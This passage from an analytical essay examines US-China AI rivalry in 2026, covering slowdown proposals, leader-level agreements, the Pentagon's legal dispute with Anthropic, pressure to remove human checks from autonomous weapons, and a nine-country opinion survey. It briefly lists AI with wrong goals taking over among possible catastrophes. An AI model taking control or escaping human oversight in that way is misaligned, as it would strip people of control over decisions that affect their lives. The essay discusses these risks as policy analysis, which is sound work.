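The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk) all endorsed the September essay within days. Their endorsements committed them to little because, as Sinha noted, none of them named a rate of progress he would accept. Altman did make one real commitment. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that he promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

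President Trump refused. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that on 14 September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. After meeting Xi Jinping later that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Yet if he is right that the lead is a year or more, the country can pace development more than Amodei's critics think without losing that lead.

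Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump and calls a slowdown "self-sabotage". He argues that China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months, and that Amodei's rules would stop American companies from competing. The rules would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw weights that other people have downloaded. This is a reason to write separate rules for those models, but it does not show that the United States would lose its lead in the best closed models by pausing to test them.

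Other critics think the companies should not set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He predicts that evaluators who have desks at Anthropic, earn far less than its staff and have no legal power would end up either applying for jobs there or being outmatched. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron's fraud came to light.

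The November essay partly answers Karpf, since it calls for legal requirements and would let the government block models. But Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Anthropic has lobbied for only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft, would have restricted the government's power to stop dangerous models. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligence altogether.

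China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, remarks that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy. The state-run Global Times also interviewed Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models.

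Xiang is right that Amodei wants both cooperation and containment. Amodei thinks containment gives the democracies time to cooperate safely. Beijing has little reason to accept that explanation from a company that would profit from the restrictions.

### The security dilemma

A lead in AI can create a security dilemma like the one over minerals, in which each side's precautions alarm the other even though neither wants a conflict. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell a defensive measure from preparation for an attack, and a lead in AI is ambiguous in this way. The democracies may want an extra year to test their models, but Beijing may see it as a year in which the United States develops weapons that China cannot match, while chip controls stop China from catching up.

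AI makes this worse because governments cannot count it as they count planes and missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that the two sides may therefore disagree about which is stronger, and might both enter a war expecting to win. A government might also go into a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers.

Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American programme if it believed American companies were close to AGI. An attack on Taiwan would threaten the supply of nearly every leading AI chip, so the allies would suffer even if they had no part in the race.

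The parts of Amodei's plan affect the dilemma in opposite ways. When an American company delays a model to test it, China loses at most an early chance to copy it. A chip ban deprives China of chips and makes it more likely to respond. Pacing within the existing lead should therefore worry Beijing much less than trying to widen the lead first.

### Would a larger lead help to reach an agreement?

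Supporters of a large lead think it would improve the terms for talks with China. Their argument has four premises:

1. Evenly matched rivals cannot slow down, because each fears that the other will pull ahead.
2. A country with a long lead can afford to slow down.
3. A rival that cannot catch up gains more from a deal than from carrying on.
4. The leader will use its position to seek a deal.

Amodei argued for the first premise in an interview with ChinaTalk, saying that if the United States and China were "neck and neck at every stage", basically nothing would restrain either. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations, although they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Anthropic expects that a lead of 12 to 24 months would make it easier to engage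 Chinese experts on safety.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A long lead lets a government slow down, but it also makes a deal seem less necessary. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said after the September summit. The third premise is also doubtful, because a losing country could respond by taking more risks or stealing more technology.

Opponents argue that seeking dominance provokes the very race it is meant to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a country is racing if its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country refuses rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. For much of their argument, they even grant that AGI may come soon and give whoever controls it a decisive advantage. Their own premises are these:

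1. Racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including for the winner.
2. Reaching AGI first may not bring lasting dominance.
3. A country can influence whether its rival races.
4. Cooperation, perhaps combined with careful deterrence, would bring most of the benefits with much less risk.

They define a catastrophe as something that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they list five. AI with the wrong goals could take over, or someone could use obedient AI to seize power. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. A series of smaller shocks could make society collapse, or people could gradually hand control to AI systems that each behave as intended. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who dismisses one still has to address the others. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would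 be about 23%.

Supporters of racing usually treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, but it stops being one if racing adds enough danger, as the formal models also show. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against a rival that was certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible.

Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose a race it had started. They want the United States to work on safety both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking China.

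The critics' weakest claim is that American racing would make China race. Years of American chip controls and talk about winning have not visibly led it to. China's apparent restraint supports the view that there is no race to superintelligence for the United States to win, but it also suggests that Beijing is harder to provoke than the critics fear. The critics can answer that China would react differently if it believed AGI was close.

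Amodei's disagreement with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is narrower than it first appears. A bloc that accepted rules to slow its own developers would not be racing by their definition. But it would still be trying to slow its rival, and the two sides differ mainly over whether doing so makes an agreement with China easier or harder to reach.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

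Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 produced the main written agreement so far, which is very short. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took "November" to mean the two leaders' planned meeting in Shenzhen.

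The Chinese State Council published a nearly identical text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints beside the American one. One difference is that the Chinese text refers to AI and the American one to "super intelligence", even though the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also uses "artificial intelligence".

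The White House did not name the officials who would run the channel, explain how it would work or say what would count as an incident, as the Arabic-language news site Arab48 noted. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides were discussing out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by groups other than governments.

A hotline between the United States and China could stop either country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, Washington could call Beijing early to explain that the break-in was unintended. Neither country would have to measure the other's models or slow down its own. But each would have to admit embarrassing failures to a rival, and unless they agree on what counts as an incident, either could easily decide that a failure need not be reported.

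The agreement doesn't limit how capable AI may become or how fast it may advance. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. Xi, by contrast, spoke about keeping AI "always under human control". In November 2024 the two governments had made a narrower promise not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) urges them to extend their talks to recursive self-improvement and loss of control.

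The September agreement does little to support the case for a large lead. The United States was clearly ahead when it negotiated, but it refused to discuss slowing down, and two evenly matched countries would want a hotline just as much. Critics can point out that the two governments cooperated on a shared danger despite the chip controls, though so far they have done so only where neither had to slow down.

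### From San Francisco to Shenzhen

The San Francisco Declaration and the new American rule on chips in foreign data centres came out days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. If pressure improves the terms for talks, that meeting should have produced more than the September summit did, but if pressure provokes China, Beijing should have broken off the talks or retaliated.

Neither clearly happened. Beijing criticised the declaration, but the leaders still met. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The Chinese account repeated Xi's phrase about human control. Bessent described an understanding on military decisions, but it appeared in no written statement, according to Voice of America. The September texts therefore remain the firmest thing the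 two governments have put in writing about AI incidents.

A few days is too short a time for a fair test. Beijing could still retaliate with mineral controls when the trade truce runs out in January 2027, and the new chip rule will take time to affect Chinese developers. If the rule slows them badly, Beijing will have more reason both to bargain and to retaliate.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

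On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so China, which Pax Silica left out, would help write the compact.

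Burnham and Xi already use nearly the same words about human control, so a commitment to it should be easy to sign. But it would achieve little unless governments also agreed on what counts as losing control. Independent checks would achieve more but would be much harder to negotiate, because governments would have to let outsiders examine their most valuable companies, and Trump opposes "globalist regulation". Disclosure of incidents looks like the best place to start. A common definition of an incident and a reporting deadline would fill the largest gap in the September agreement, and the United States and China could accept both without giving up any capability.

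## Release decisions and military use under pressure

While governments discuss limits on AI, developers are deciding when to release each model to people outside the company, and armed forces are deciding what to use it for, from paperwork to choosing targets. Developing a model, releasing it and putting it to military use are separate decisions, and a rival's progress can affect one without affecting the others. For example, a company can finish a model and keep it private for months, and an army can use a model that its developer released for office work.

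### Does a close rival shorten testing?

Critics of racing claim that when a rival is close, developers test their models for less time and armies use them more widely, because they are more likely to lose the lead if they delay.

Testing times would be the most direct evidence, but shorter tests are not always worse. A company that cuts its tests from 12 weeks to six may have automated them. A company's stated reasons can show which rival it is worried about, but a company worried about OpenAI may cite China instead because that reason is better received in Washington.

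Comparing testing times across periods would be more convincing. If American developers hurry mainly because they fear China, they probably tested for less time when Chinese models were four months behind than when they were 14 months behind. If they mainly fear one another, their tests probably get shorter whenever an American competitor launches a strong model, however far behind Chinese models are.

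President Trump cited the US lead over China when he postponed his order on AI oversight in May 2026. The order he later signed allowed less time for official tests, but the tests were voluntary, so the shorter period is not evidence that any developer released a model sooner.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy on 9 January that describes military AI as "a race" in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). In it, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research means making a system pursue the goals people intend. He wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release.

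Hegseth's strategy lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech published by Air University, he said, "we are blowing up these barriers". He also ordered monthly reports on how fast the main projects deploy AI, but the published strategy does not require a comparable measure of how often the systems make mistakes.

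Hegseth's strategy is a documented case of a government giving rivalry as a reason to use AI sooner. But he writes only of "adversaries", never naming China, and says the pace of American companies is fuelling the race. The strategy is an instruction, so it does not show how much testing the military has dropped.

Commercial rivalry explains some hurried releases at least as well as rivalry between states does. Z.ai's test results affect its share price, and Anthropic, which replaced Mythos 5 after only 12 weeks, competes mainly with other American companies.

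### The limited release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic could have sold its Mythos Preview model widely, but released it only to selected partners, such as the developers of Firefox, because it was so good at hacking. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model with strong safeguards, to the public.

A staged release gives defenders a head start. If they repair a flaw in April, an attacker who gets a similar model in July can no longer exploit that flaw. The head start lasts until someone else releases a comparable model, so it depends on how far behind the competitors are. Judging by Kimi K3, Chinese developers were still well behind in July. If one of them had been two weeks from publishing a similar model, defenders would have had little time to repair flaws.

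The American lead therefore made restraint more useful, as supporters of a democratic lead would expect. Rivalry with China may even have been a reason for restraint, because a public release would have given Chinese companies a chance to distil the model.

But Anthropic limited only the release and kept developing stronger models. It also skipped British tests of Mythos 5.1 before the September release without explaining why, so outsiders cannot tell whether competition was the reason.

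### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was willing to supply the military. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic's contracts did not cover mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human.

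Hegseth's strategy made a clash likely by directing the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days.

The Pentagon argued that a private supplier should not dictate how the military operates. This is a reasonable concern in a democracy, because voters cannot remove the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, as they can a president. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes the military decisions and may choose another supplier. But because agencies can legally buy Americans' personal data in bulk, a promise to obey the law would not rule out the surveillance he feared.

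His objection to autonomous weapons was more limited. He thought that they might one day "prove critical" to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, but it had not accepted.

The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would stop contractors from using its products in military work. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its limits. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since the Pentagon was treating his company as a danger and its model as essential.

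On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the military was still using it in the war on Iran.

Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not leave the military without frontier AI. If a military simply switches to a competitor when one supplier sets limits, commercial rivalry can widen military use even without a foreign rival.

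### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each basis in a separate court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, finding that the government was retaliating against the company for its public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

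Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports two of her reasons. Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he labelled the company a risk, and the government was still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with it.

A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the department considered necessary and within the contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

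The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence for this fear. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said that its terms of use ruled out an operation the military might carry out. The latter is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February that the company had never objected to a particular operation, unless Anthropic was only answering a question about its terms.

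Both rulings can stand. The law in the San Francisco case applies only if the supplier had a bad motive, and the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had none. But the majority in Washington held that the other law requires only a reasonable fear of harm. The dissenting judge thought both laws require a bad motive.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but other agencies can still use Claude. In October, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reported that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

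### Did officials invoke China?

The Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons in order to compete with rivals such as China, according to The Republic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, came to see Anthropic's limits as an irrational obstacle to giving swarms of drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy. He said he needed a "reliable, steady partner" for such work.

The reasons the two courts examined were Anthropic's criticism in the press and the fear that it would interfere with its own models. Neither reason had much to do with China.

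Rivalry with China does not obviously explain the dispute over surveillance either. Amodei supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and for catching spies. SecurityWeek quoted Michael as complaining that Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to "bulk-collect public information on people".

Anthropic and its supporters also cited foreign rivals. Amodei told CBS News that the country had to defend itself from "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia" (Fortune, 2026). *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the appeals court in October that Anthropic's position strengthened the American lead in AI.

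Rivalry with China helps explain why the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons, but not why the government punished Anthropic when it could have hired a competitor instead. Judge Lin's finding that the government retaliated explains the punishment better, although the appeals court considered the Pentagon's fear of interference reasonable.

### How speed removes human checks

The military argument for autonomy has three premises:

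1. A side that decides faster can act before its opponent responds.
2. Waiting for a human to approve each decision takes time.
3. When one side stops waiting, the other has to do the same or fight at a disadvantage.

If all three are true, both sides end up with fewer human checks, and neither keeps the advantage it was seeking.

Michael's example was Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence that would place some weapons in space. They would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile flying at five times the speed of sound, according to Pirate Wires. If detecting the missile takes 20 seconds and reaching it takes 50, a person has 20 seconds to decide. If the enemy then builds a missile that cuts the total to 70 seconds, the person has no time to decide, and the defender must automate the decision or let the missile through.

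This argument is strongest when the enemy sets the deadline and the target is an incoming weapon, and weaker for attacks that an army plans itself. A single team checking the 1,000 targets that the US military chose in Iran in one day would have had about 86 seconds for each, while ten teams splitting the list would have had more than 14 minutes. Commanders can gain time for checks by adding staff or striking more slowly, although a slower campaign gives the enemy more time to hide.

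Speed also helps little if the decisions are bad. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one helps the enemy, however quickly it fires. Amodei's point about reliability therefore matters even to a commander who cares only about winning.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military also wants faster decisions. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. A human would still approve each attack but might no longer check it properly. Liao expects fatal mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

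Rendall and colleagues fear that the same pressure could extend to nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that humans will make launch decisions, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. A weaker state that was falling behind might be tempted to follow it, for fear of an attack that would kill its leaders before they could respond.

### When allies have different rules

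Allies who fight together can pressure one another to remove human checks. The AUKUS partners, for example, plan to use their new undersea drones partly for strikes. Suppose American rules let such a drone attack by itself, while British rules require an officer's approval. If a British sensor finds a target and an American drone destroys it without that approval, Britain has contributed to an attack that its own rules forbid. If the whole force waits for the British officer, the Americans lose the speed they wanted.

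The partners could adopt the stricter rule for joint missions, or use the British drones only for surveillance. Either way, each partner has to know what the other's drones are allowed to do, and a software update can change that. Hegseth wants to update AI systems "faster than the enemy can adapt", and allies may not be able to check the updates that quickly. An ally that insists on more checks may get a smaller part in the operation, which gives it a reason to relax its rules.

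A contract for "any lawful use" does not remove the problem either, because an ally's forces must also obey their own country's law. Disputes with suppliers can also affect allies. A British company that works for the Pentagon may have to keep Claude out of that work even if the British government is happy to use it.

### What people in nine countries accept

Public opinion could also limit what governments do with military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine.

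| Role of the AI | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Supports human decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Recommends actions to a human | Suggests safe evacuation routes | Suggests attacks during combat |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield |

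In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones and rated the autonomous weapon lowest, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system, so people would probably have been less willing to accept an autonomous weapon for attack.

Support depended most on what people thought of AI in general. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of belief in AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support for the six uses on average, compared with 0.17 for willingness to use military force. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the autonomous weapon, but their views of the six uses as a whole hardly differed from other people's.

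The survey gives little sign that fear of China makes people accept military AI. Trust in China had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. Distrust of Russia was associated with greater support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. This fits Walt's theory that states respond to the nearest threat, but the theory would also predict a link with China in Taiwan.

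Jungherr and colleagues unexpectedly found that people who considered AI more dangerous were slightly more supportive of military AI. They suggest that some people may want their country to have a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it, which would be the reasoning behind a security dilemma. But people who consider AI dangerous may simply think it is powerful, and a single survey is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

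Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people in the same country. Public opinion is therefore unlikely to be the main reason if allied governments adopt very different rules for military AI. The survey took place before the American strikes on Iran and did not include Japan, South Korea or Ukraine. Respondents in China may also have been reluctant to criticise their own armed forces.

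### The oral understanding between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Bessent first said the understanding was that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version would require a human to take part in every decision to fire, while the second could let a general approve an operation and then leave drones to choose their own targets for days.

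VOA noted that the understanding does not appear in any written statement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports a more general call by Xi to keep AI under human control. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), more than a week after the meeting neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

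A commitment to keep humans involved would be hard to check even if the two governments wrote it down. An inspector could count drones, but whether a drone waits for a human's approval depends on its software, which its owner could change after the inspector left. Each government would also have to decide how much information and time to think a human must have before approval counts as involvement.

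Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", although in the same interview he said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead." The understanding is hard to separate from competition, because the wish to act faster than China is one of the main reasons to remove human checks. If either side suspected the other of secretly automating its weapons, it would have a strong reason to do the same.

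The United States is meanwhile expanding its autonomous forces. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to increase the military's use of AI and drones. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the American military adopts AI. Such a law would bind American forces more firmly than an oral understanding, whatever China did, but Congress had passed neither bill by late November.
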